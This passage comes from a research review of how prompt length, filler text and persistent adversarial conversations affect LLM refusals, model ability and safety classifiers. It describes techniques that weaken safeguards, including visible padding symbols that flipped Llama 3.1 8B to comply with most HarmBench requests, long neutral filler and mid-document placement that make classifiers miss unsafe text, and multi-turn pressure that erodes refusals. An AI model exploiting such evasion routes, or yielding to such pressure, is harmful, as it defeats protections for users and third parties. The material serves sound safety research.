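Only one of these experiments varied the number of unrelated turns. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions, each on its own and at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns. In one series, the earlier turns were procedural confirmations unrelated to the question. As these turns accumulated, the ratio of correct to wrong answers rose in all three models. The models could also answer "I don't know", and the ratio of these answers to wrong ones rose in Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 7B but fell in DeepSeek 7B.

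This experiment is close to what a study of refusals would need, but it used factual questions instead of harmful ones. Its results don't support the idea that unrelated turns steadily degrade a model's behavior, though 21 short turns make a much shorter conversation than one lasting several hours.

Models did respond less safely in real conversations that were much longer. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had current models write the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more of the earlier messages. After the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the chat, 100 more messages still made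 a model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm, but had no clear effect on how often it actively assisted with harm.

These results fit OpenAI's 2025 warning about long interactions and add measurements. They are weak evidence about filler, because the added messages came from the same person's troubled conversation. Replacing those messages with an equal number of tokens from an unrelated conversation about drains would show how much of the 11-point rise was due to length.

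The steepest declines come from conversations in which the user keeps pursuing a harmful request. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and pursued the same aim throughout. The table shows the percentage of replies that a safety classifier labelled safe. Message numbers include both speakers' messages, so message 11 is the model's sixth reply and message 101 is its fifty-first.

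| Model and request | First reply | Message 11 | Message 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline happened early. GPT-OSS-20B's rate on the medical request fell 44 points over its first five further replies and only 18 over the next 45. If each added token had the same effect, the rate should have fallen far more over the next 45 replies than over the first five, though a rate that is already low has less room to fall. Pressure and earlier concessions explain the early drop more easily than length does.

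The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history affects the model, but they don't claim it is the only cause. A message can look harmless and still pursue the original aim, and as the chat got longer, repeated requests and the model's own unsafe replies also built up. The experiment used only two requests, so it can't show how common such declines are.

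### A length-matched chat control

To separate these causes, an experimenter would need several histories with the same number of tokens, as counted by the tested model's tokenizer. Each could end with the same question about the phone.

| History before the request | What it adds to the previous row |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| The drainage report in one message | Length |
| The report split over 50 messages, each with a neutral reply | Turns |
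| The same, with the model's own helpful replies | A record of compliance |

Helpful replies are longer than "Acknowledged", so to match the histories' length, the experimenter would need to pad the neutral replies with varied, meaningless small talk or shorten the user's messages in the last version. If the token-count hypothesis is right, the last three histories should lower refusals equally. If the record of compliance is the cause, the last should lower them more than the other two. The experimenter should also spread the same number of tokens over 10 turns in one version and 200 in another, since turns and tokens normally increase together.

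The tested model should write the helpful replies itself, because it may not treat invented replies as its own. The experimenter would save the finished chat and reuse it unchanged before every harmful request and its harmless counterpart. They would have to discard any chat in which the model declined something, because refusals carried over strongly in Yang and colleagues' tests. Practical subjects such as drains would make the cleanest filler, and emotional conversations of the same length would be a separate condition.

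Another version would repeat the system prompt just before the request. If refusals fell in the ordinary long chat but recovered in this version, and repeating the prompt did not also increase refusals in a short chat, a likely cause of the drop would be that the system prompt loses influence as the chat gets longer.

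## Adding length without content

A long chat about drains adds a subject and a record of helpful replies as well as length. To test the effect of length alone, an experimenter can add tokens with almost no content, such as blank space, or hide the added tokens from the model. If a model became more willing to help with the partner's phone after 100,000 blank tokens, the subject of the filler could not be the reason.

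Apart from a few safety tests already described, nearly all experiments with such filler measure ability, such as whether a model can still solve a school maths problem. Their results conflict on whether length alone reduces it. A further safety test found a large rise in harmful compliance, but it added so few tokens that length is an unlikely cause. The ability experiments are useful because lost ability could also explain any change in refusals, but any conclusion about missing refusals drawn from wrong answers is an inference.

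### The arithmetic of dilution

A model contains many attention heads, units that each weigh the earlier tokens in their own way. A head gives every token a score, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides by the total for all tokens, so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose that n filler tokens all have the same score and that the request, treated as a single token, scores g points higher. The request's share of the head's attention is then

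a = 1 ÷ (1 + n × exp(−g))

where exp(−g) is e to the power of −g. With g = 8, the request gets about 3,000 times as much weight as any one filler token. That is enough to dominate a short context but not a long one.

| Filler tokens | Request's share when g = 8 | g needed for a share of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.96 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.09 | 10.3 |
| 133,000 (the drainage report) | 0.02 | 11.8 |

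The advantage the request needs grows by only about 0.7 each time the filler doubles. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version of both results in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. If at least m tokens score within g points of the target, the target's share is at most 1 ÷ (1 + m × exp(−g)). The target's advantage must grow with the logarithm of the length to guarantee it a fixed share in the worst case.

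In practice, filler tokens don't all score the same, and the differences matter more than the number of tokens. If 30,000 neutral tokens each score 12 points below the request, the request's share of attention is about 0.84. Adding ten tokens that score only 1 point below the request reduces its share to about 0.21. It would take roughly 600,000 extra neutral tokens to reduce it as much. On this arithmetic, a few sentences that an attention head scores as high as the request could matter more than the whole drainage report.

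Developers can also counteract dilution. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a test in which researchers scaled up a model's attention scores with the logarithm of the input length, which widens the gap between high and low scores. At 64,000 tokens, the model's success rate at finding a single hidden item rose from 1% to 100%. The text stayed the same, so this is good evidence that dilution caused those failures. On the harder task of following a chain of variables, success rose only from 0% to 21%. The model had managed just 17% at 16,000 tokens, so attention was not its main problem on that task.

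The formula describes one head, but a model has many, and some may stay focused on the request while others do not. A small share also doesn't mean that the model ignores the request. Experiments are needed to find out how small the share can get before behaviour changes.

### Blank and hidden filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer input makes models perform worse even when they can find everything they need. They split ordinary test problems into the evidence and the final question, and put essays by the programmer Paul Graham between them as filler. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

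The clearest result came from Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 30,000 tokens of filler, the model copied 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, as many as it did without filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. "Perfect retrieval" is a less accurate description of some other results, because Llama copied less reliably on other tasks and the second open model, Mistral 7B, copied far fewer MMLU problems correctly at this length.

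Essays could distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They also moved the blank space above the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. In a third test, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but still treated them as 30,000 tokens apart. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost in each case.

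| Task | Essays between | Blank space between | Blank space above | Hidden filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Blank space did less damage than essays on every task, so the content of the filler mattered. Distance also mattered on the addition task, where the loss fell from 48 points to 20 when the evidence was next to the question, with the blank space above. On MMLU, the loss hardly changed with this layout, which is the best support in these results for an effect of length alone. This layout is also the most similar to typing a request below a pasted report.

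Larger commercial models held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and nothing on the addition task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. The exception was a Claude model, whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing would score higher, so the model must often have given no valid option. It may have declined to answer or answered in the wrong form, but Du and colleagues don't explain the result. Their figures for Claude on two of the other tasks are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error, so the Claude results need some caution.

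Some of the failures looked like refusals. In one example, after 25,000 blank tokens, a model wrote that x2 was 100 and then declined to finish the sum, saying it did not have the value of x2. Du and colleagues also left the commercial models out of the copying test because these models occasionally refused to copy the evidence when the input was long. These tasks were harmless, so, like Eliav's false-premise questions, they show that length can make a model decline for reasons unrelated to safety.

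Much of the loss was reversible. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem from that copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its score on school maths rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. The model could still solve the problems, but less reliably when they were in the long prompt.

Hidden reasoning before the answer might have a similar effect, since a model can restate the request while it reasons. Bansal and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this always works: a reasoning token can carry information about the target only in proportion to the attention it gives the target, so reasoning doesn't help if no step attends to it. In their tests, small Qwen3 models searched for a single error in computer code or bank records. Reasoning helped with short inputs but helped less as the inputs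 grew. However, the surrounding code and records were closely related to the error, so the tests did not use neutral filler.

### Liu's objection

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hiding tokens itself disturbs the model. Hidden tokens still count towards the positions of the tokens after them, so the model receives a text that jumps, for example, from position 100 to position 30,100 with nothing in between. This never happens in training, so a loss could come from the gap instead of the length.

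To test this, Liu placed one statement in a long context, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended the prompt by asking for the code. The surrounding text was neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same neutral text masked from attention, or competing statements about the codes of rivers and other things. Liu kept the length and the statement's position the same in each comparison.

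Qwen2.5 1.5B still found the right code at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text. When Liu hid the same text, accuracy fell to about 50%. If length alone had caused that drop, the visible text should have lowered accuracy at least as much, but it had almost no effect. Competing statements cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu also measured how much attention the model gave the statement, using the eight heads that focused on it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials with five models, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss (how much less probable the right answer became), while the logarithm of the length explained only 2% to 8%. These trials used contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. In two models tested between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variance,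 and length explained 2% or 3%.

Qwen2.5 1.5B did well until the statement's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then quickly got worse. In the formula above, with g = 8, the share would reach 0.35 at about 5,500 filler tokens. If refusals have a similar threshold, which nobody has tested, the refusal rate could stay steady over a wide range of lengths and then fall sharply.

Liu's competing statements are a poor guide to other on-topic filler, because many of them contradicted the right answer. The average 32,000-token context contained about 50 statements that gave the river a different code, and a person couldn't have told which was correct either. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no statement contradicted the answer and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Statements that only had the same format made almost no difference. A manual for the phone's lock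 screen doesn't contradict a request to get into a phone, so these results suggest it might compete with the request very little.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested whether related passages distract a model even when they don't contradict the answer. They gave two small models one passage that contained the answer and 19 closely related passages that did not. When they replaced 15 of the 19 with less related passages of about equal length, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 30.5% for Phi-2 and from 22.0% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, though the second increase could be due to chance. The models scored 52.5% and 51.5% when given only the passage with the answer, so the replacement recovered no more than about a fifth of the accuracy lost by adding the 19 passages.

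Length may account for part of the remaining loss, but the four closely related passages that Repantis and colleagues left in may also contribute. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that, in experiments on questions about several documents, a small proportion of highly distracting passages dominated the model's attention, and removing 90% of them might recover only a fraction of the lost performance. The ten extra tokens in the worked example above have the same effect for the same reason.

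Liu's own results include an exception involving blank space. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, and 53.9% when Liu hid that text. With 4,096 tokens of blank space it scored 36.0%, though 2,048 tokens caused no similar drop. Blank space therefore did far more damage than meaningful or random text would be expected to do, even though Du and colleagues chose it because it should distract least. Long runs of it may be as unfamiliar to a model as a gap in positions. Liu accepts that some forms of length can harm reasoning.

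The objection weakens the evidence from hidden and blank filler, but it doesn't refute Du and colleagues' first result, in which ordinary, visible essays cut Llama's MMLU accuracy by 24.2 points. Liu did not test visible text beyond 4,096 tokens on MMLU. The studies also used different tasks. Finding a code is simple, while answering an exam question requires the model to combine what it finds with what it knows, and length may harm performance more on questions like these.

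Liu's models were also very small. All had at most 3 billion parameters, except a 7-billion-parameter model used to repeat the hidden-filler test. Only Qwen2.5 1.5B received up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, and OLMo 2 1B's accuracy had already dropped to 91% with 2,048 tokens. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the results show that attention predicts failure but not that it causes failure.

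### Context rot and the lost middle

Chroma, whose report gave "context rot" its name, found that models' performance fell faster with length when the question and the planted sentence were less similar in meaning. This would fit the formula if a weaker match gave the sentence a smaller score advantage, but Chroma did not measure attention, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about old chats, once with the whole history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant 300 or so. Every model family did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer more often when the full history left the answer uncertain. When the task was to find a planted sentence, the models together refused only 69 of 194,480 times. This suggests that long harmless text does not by itself cause many refusals,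 and that the task makes a large difference.

Added length can hurt performance more when it changes where the task appears in the prompt. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information at either end, an effect now called "lost in the middle". In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 50 school maths problems, each placed among other problems with worked solutions. With 64,000 tokens of filler, every model solved at least 90% of the test problems when they came last. When the test problems were in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8%, but five of the nine models stayed within 6 points.

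When Zhang and colleagues used 8,000 tokens of filler and repeated the problem at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual score. So the models could still solve the problems, and the position of the problem had prevented them from doing so. They had often solved a filler problem instead. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the real problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it came last. A model that answered the filler instead of a harmful request would neither refuse the request nor fulfil it.

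Irrelevant text does not always do more damage as it gets longer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested irrelevant passages of 1 to 300 tokens. The harm to the correct answer stopped growing at about 50 tokens, although models repeated more of the irrelevant text when it was longer. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed batches of items with about the same success rate even when added noise more than doubled the length. Fu and colleagues' safety results are similar, since most of the small average decline had already occurred with the shorter book text. The presence of other text may therefore matter more than its amount, though the similarity between the performance and safety results doesn't prove a common cause.

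Meaningless tokens can even improve a model's performance. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested the effect of putting dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, after showing the model five examples in the same format. DeepSeek V3's success rate at solving systems of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18.4% to 36.4%. The same filler placed before the question brought no improvement. The extra tokens seem to let a model do more computation before it answers. Putting blank filler after a harmful request could therefore give the model extra computation as well as a longer prompt.

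### What happens when the filler comes out

If length alone hurts, removing filler should help. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, cut prompts to a quarter of their length in two ways. One method removed the middle of the prompt regardless of content, and the other removed only text the task did not need. The table shows the share of correct answers on BABILong, a test that scatters a few simple facts through passages from books.

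| Model | Full prompt | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 to 33.3 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 to 72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 to 93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Removing the middle of the prompt made the models do much worse because it usually removed the facts as well. Fewer than 1% of the prompts kept all of them. When Arjmandi removed only the irrelevant text, the two weaker models improved and the two stronger ones hardly changed, so the first result doesn't show that shorter contexts make models worse.

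Arjmandi attributes the flat results to a ceiling effect, since a model that already does well has little room to improve. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.7, which got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Its errors apparently had little to do with the amount of filler. But the prompts were fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens, and some contained no filler to begin with.

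The same mistake is possible in a test of refusals. If an agent refuses less often after a developer shortens its history, the cut may have removed a safety instruction from the system prompt or an early message that revealed the user's purpose. The developer would need to keep everything that bears on the decision to refuse, which is harder than keeping a few known facts.

### From wrong answers to missing refusals

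No experiment has added neutral text to a chat model's prompt and measured the model's ability, its attention to the request and its refusals together. The closest evidence is from safety classifiers. Chen and colleagues found that the classifiers' attention to unsafe text and their detection of it both fell as the amount of harmless text increased. The rest of the connection between these results and refusals is inferred.

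Refusing a blunt request may be more like finding a code than solving an exam question, because noticing the request and recognising it as harmful take little reasoning. If so, neutral filler above the request should have little effect, as Fu and colleagues found in most of their models. Length could weaken refusals more when a request seems innocent until the model combines it with other facts, since recognising the harm then takes more reasoning. The question about the partner's phone falls between these two cases because the harm depends on the words "without the partner noticing".

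Lost ability could also raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on whether the weakened model replies that it lacks information, as in Du and colleagues' example, or responds to something else in the context, as Zhang and colleagues' models did. This could explain why random tokens raised refusals in one of Hadeliya and colleagues' agents and lowered them in another, while both got worse at harmless tasks. But the decline in both agents doesn't show that the same fault changed their refusal rates.

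### Padding symbols

Another safety test used padding symbols, meaningless filler that a program adds to shorter prompts so that it can run several prompts of equal length at once. The program should hide these symbols from the model, but programming errors sometimes leave them visible. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) imitated this error by placing between 1 and 128 visible padding symbols before each prompt in tests of ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

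The safety test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a safety classifier labeled Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The model mostly refused when fewer than 32 filler symbols were added to the prompt. With 128, it complied with 155 of the 200 requests (77.5%). The margin of error is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the change.

Length can't plausibly explain it either. In English, 128 tokens is about 100 words, fewer than many system prompts contain. If any 128 tokens could do this, a short greeting and a few instructions would undo the model's safety training. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, which included Llama 3.1 8B, the agent-style system prompt had little effect without tools. Ordinary dilution is also too weak, because with g = 8 in the formula above, the request keeps 96% of the attention when 128 filler tokens are added.

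Unfamiliar input is a better explanation. The model never attends to padding symbols in normal training, so it has had no chance to learn that they mean nothing. The symbols might also attract far more attention than ordinary words do. The request would then lose attention because of the kind of token added rather than the number. Himelstein and colleagues did not measure attention, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

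Himelstein and colleagues measured how much the padding changed the models' activations. The changes were largest in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, while the Gemma models were especially stable. Llama 3.1 8B was not among the four most affected, yet its refusals fell sharply, so a large overall change in activations doesn't seem necessary for a model to become less safe. The researchers report rates of compliance with harmful requests only for Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unknown whether the other models became less safe or merely less coherent. Llama 2 7B, for example, gave an empty answer to a simple question padded with 8 symbols, and strings of unconnected words when the padding was 32 symbols or more.

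An experimenter could separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of their number by replacing them with an equal number of ordinary tokens. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports a similar comparison, measuring ability in diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions instead of adding one token after another. Extra mask symbols lowered the scores of two versions of LLaDA by up to 23 and 27 points, while repeated dots lowered them by up to 3 and 10. In another model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects. The equivalent test for Llama 3.1 8B would put either 128 padding symbols, 128 dots or 128 tokens of the drainage report above the same harmful requests. If only the padding symbols raised harmful compliance, the number of tokens could not be the cause.

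## Safety classifiers reading long text

Companies often run a safety classifier alongside a chat model, so filler could weaken a product's protection by affecting the classifier, even if the chat model refused as often as before. Classifiers are easier to study than chat models because they output a label instead of an open-ended answer that somebody has to score. One experiment with classifiers separates the effect of a text's length from the effect of diluting its harmful part more directly than any experiment on chat models has.

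### One unsafe passage in a long text

In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested 13 classifiers on short passages labelled safe or unsafe in 17 public safety benchmarks. They surrounded each passage with neutral Wikipedia text until the total reached one of eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. The longest texts are about 44,000 tokens, a third of the length of the drainage report. They ran two of the classifiers at both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results.

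To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers also made texts of the same lengths by repeating the unsafe passage, so they contained only unsafe material. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe texts that the classifiers detected.

| What fills the text | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

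The fall with copies is about 35% of the fall with neutral text (17.9 ÷ 50.9). If the copies capture the whole effect of length alone, length accounts for about a third of the decline and the filler's content accounts for the rest. Texts of equal length had very different effects, which contradicts the strict token-count hypothesis, though length still seems to matter somewhat.

The 35% figure is uncertain because repetition also adds evidence of harm. A 32,768-word text holds more than 300 copies of a 100-word passage, and each copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm. Even at 256 words, detection was 9.4 points higher with copies than with neutral text. The extra copies may therefore have hidden some of the drop in detection caused by length. But hundreds of identical passages are unlike ordinary text, which may itself have lowered detection.

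No control could fully solve this problem, because an experimenter who changes the length of a text can hold constant either the amount of unsafe material or its share of the text, but not both. Filling the text with many different unsafe passages would at least avoid unnatural repetition.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in detection with copies to limits such as context window size and positions beyond those the models learned to handle. The effect probably varies between classifiers. The researchers examined six more closely and found no loss of detection with copies. If that is right, the other nine sets of results must have fallen by roughly 30 points on average to produce the overall figure.

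### Differences between classifiers

Long neutral text made the classifiers miss unsafe passages, but the rate at which they recognised safe ones fell by only 1.3 points on average. So the verdicts shifted towards "safe" rather than becoming random. The table shows the percentage of unsafe passages that eight of the classifiers detected in neutral text.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
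|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard performed about equally well on the shortest texts, but at 4,096 words one's detection had almost collapsed and the other's had fallen by only 2.5 points. A classifier's score on short text is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a long document. Nemotron Guard V2 did better at 32,768 words than at 4,096, so detection did not always keep falling as the text got longer.

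Part of WildGuard's collapse came from outputs that were not usable labels, which the researchers counted as wrong answers. At the longest length, 6.5% of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's outputs were also unusable, which may explain part of its smaller decline. The distinction matters in practice because a company can block a text or send it to a person when the classifier's output is unusable, whereas a clear "safe" label would let the text through.

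The position of the unsafe passage mattered more as the text grew. In user prompts of 256 words, classifiers detected passages at the start or end 6.7 points more often than passages in between, and at 16,384 words the gap was 30.9 points. Classifiers would therefore be more likely to detect an unsafe question typed below a long report than one in the middle of it, but this advantage may not last in longer prompts. When the prompts doubled to 32,768 words, detection at the very end fell from 55.5% to 31.3%.

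On-topic filler gave slightly better detection than random filler, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on the length. In the experiments that gave documents to chat models, on-topic text had the opposite effect and made the models less safe. Both results can be right, because articles about a dangerous subject may help a classifier detect danger but may also give a chat model useful material or make a request look like ordinary research. Detection also fell when the filler was not from Wikipedia. Across six classifiers, it dropped by 41 points with real chats, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

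### From attention to the verdict

To find out why detection fell, Chen and colleagues measured the share of six classifiers' attention that went to the unsafe passage, the filler and everything else, such as the classifier's instructions, at the last token before the verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, the passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the filler's share rose.

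The texts became 128 times longer, so if the passages were about the same size at every length, their share of the text fell by a factor of about 128. Attention to them was diluted by much less than that. When copies of the passage filled the text, attention to unsafe material was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

A classifier turns what it has read into a score for "unsafe" and a score for "safe". The difference is the margin:

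margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". At a margin of 1, the model assigns "unsafe" about 2.7 times the probability of "safe", and at −1 the ratio is reversed. As the amount of neutral text grew, the average margin on unsafe passages shrank in all six classifiers, and in several of them many margins fell below zero. With copies, the margins showed no general decline.

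A shrinking margin changes the verdict only when it crosses zero. Suppose filler lowers every margin by 2 points. A blatant threat that started at 5 drops to 3 and is still labeled "unsafe", while a borderline passage that started at 1 drops to −1 and is labeled "safe". Filler could therefore cause the classifier to miss mainly borderline passages, even if it lowered all margins equally.

Attention, the margin and detection were correlated across 48 combinations of classifier and length. After the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and the margin, and 0.83 between the margin and detection. They describe this as consistent with a causal chain but not strict proof of one, because an unmeasured factor could affect all three.

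The researchers then hid parts of texts that were about 8,000 words or longer. With the full text visible, the six classifiers detected 47.8% of the unsafe passages. Compared with this, detection rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the passage and the classifier's template, and fell to 24.0% when they hid the passage and left an equal amount of neutral text visible.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the recovery came from keeping the unsafe evidence, not from shortening the input. However, their comparison is a weak test of length because hiding the unsafe passage left nothing to detect, so the rate had to fall whether or not shorter input helps. Oddly, the classifiers still labelled about a quarter of these texts unsafe when they had access only to neutral text. Hiding tokens may itself disturb a model, as Liu argued about the ability experiments, so the 70.2% may not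 be entirely due to better attention.

Strengthening attention gave clearer evidence of a causal effect. The researchers selected the 5% of attention heads that focused most consistently on unsafe passages and multiplied those heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8, which raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered detection by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict, but the largest gain was less than a third of the 22.4-point gain from showing the classifier only the passage.

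### Other explanations for missed harm

Harmless text might also lead a classifier to judge the whole input safe. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues gave five models acting as classifiers 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five matching Wikipedia documents. The documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, ranging from 3% in the most stable model to 24% in Llama Guard 4. In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became wrong.

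A single document caused most of the changes, and using as many as ten caused few more. She and colleagues therefore doubt that length is the main cause. They also tested 1,569 safe queries, chosen because they tend to provoke needless refusals. The documents changed about 14% of those verdicts, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. In both tests, the documents tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which caused mistakes on harmful queries and corrected some on safe ones.

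Dilution could also explain these results. Each document in this test had at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Adding one to a 15-word query cuts the query's share of the text from 100% to about 8%, and adding nine more lowers it only to about 1%. If a classifier's attention followed the same pattern, most of the dilution would come from the first document. Weaker attention to a harmless query that sounds alarming would also make a "safe" verdict more likely.

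Neutral text can draw attention away from an unsafe passage and also act as evidence that the text is harmless. Copies of the passage do neither, so the 65% of the decline in *LongGuard* that the control leaves unexplained may combine the two effects.

A detector can fail on long text without any dilution. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a detector that compares a model's internal activations at the end of a prompt with stored activations from 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. The detector's AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

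The detector's stored examples were all short. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with longer examples, the AUROC rose to 0.722, recovering almost nine tenths of the loss. The harmful subject ran throughout these long prompts, so harmless text had not hidden it. A model's final activations shift as a text gets longer, and the detector had been comparing long prompts with short examples. The new examples may also have matched the long prompts in style, since they came from the same dataset. Even so, the result suggests that some classifiers do badly on long text mainly because their developers prepared them with short text.

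### Checking a text in pieces

If a classifier misses an unsafe passage in a long text, an obvious fix is to split the text. Chen and colleagues divided inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words, had the classifier check each chunk separately, and labelled the whole text unsafe if any chunk was. They chose the chunk size based on the text's length and left some short texts whole.

F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. When the text was not split into chunks, the average F1 of six classifiers fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 words. With chunking, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4, but the classifiers had to process about 2.9 times as many tokens at the longest length.

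The repair also caused more false alarms. The share of safe texts that the classifiers labelled unsafe rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. Every chunk is another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N chunks is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The drainage report would split into about 200 chunks of 512 words. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 200 would have a 63% chance of flagging the report, even without the question about the phone. In the experiment, the false alarm rate on 32,768-word texts ranged from 34.9% with the largest chunks to 75.5% with the smallest. Ordinary documents could cause more false alarms, because the researchers had screened theirs for unsafe content. Splitting a text can also put facts that are dangerous only together into different chunks.

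Another fix widened the gap between high and low attention scores in the selected heads. It raised the average F1 across all lengths from 64.9 to 76.4, less than the 82.0 from chunking, but it caused fewer false alarms (21.9%). It requires access to the classifier's internals, which a company renting a closed classifier does not have.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced the same trade-off with much longer text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they developed probes, small classifiers that read a chat model's activations instead of its text. They tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, either alone or among related computer code that filled most of a million-token window. They also had three Gemini models classify the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each classifier missed.

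| Classifier | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Probe with attention | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Probe with attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 |

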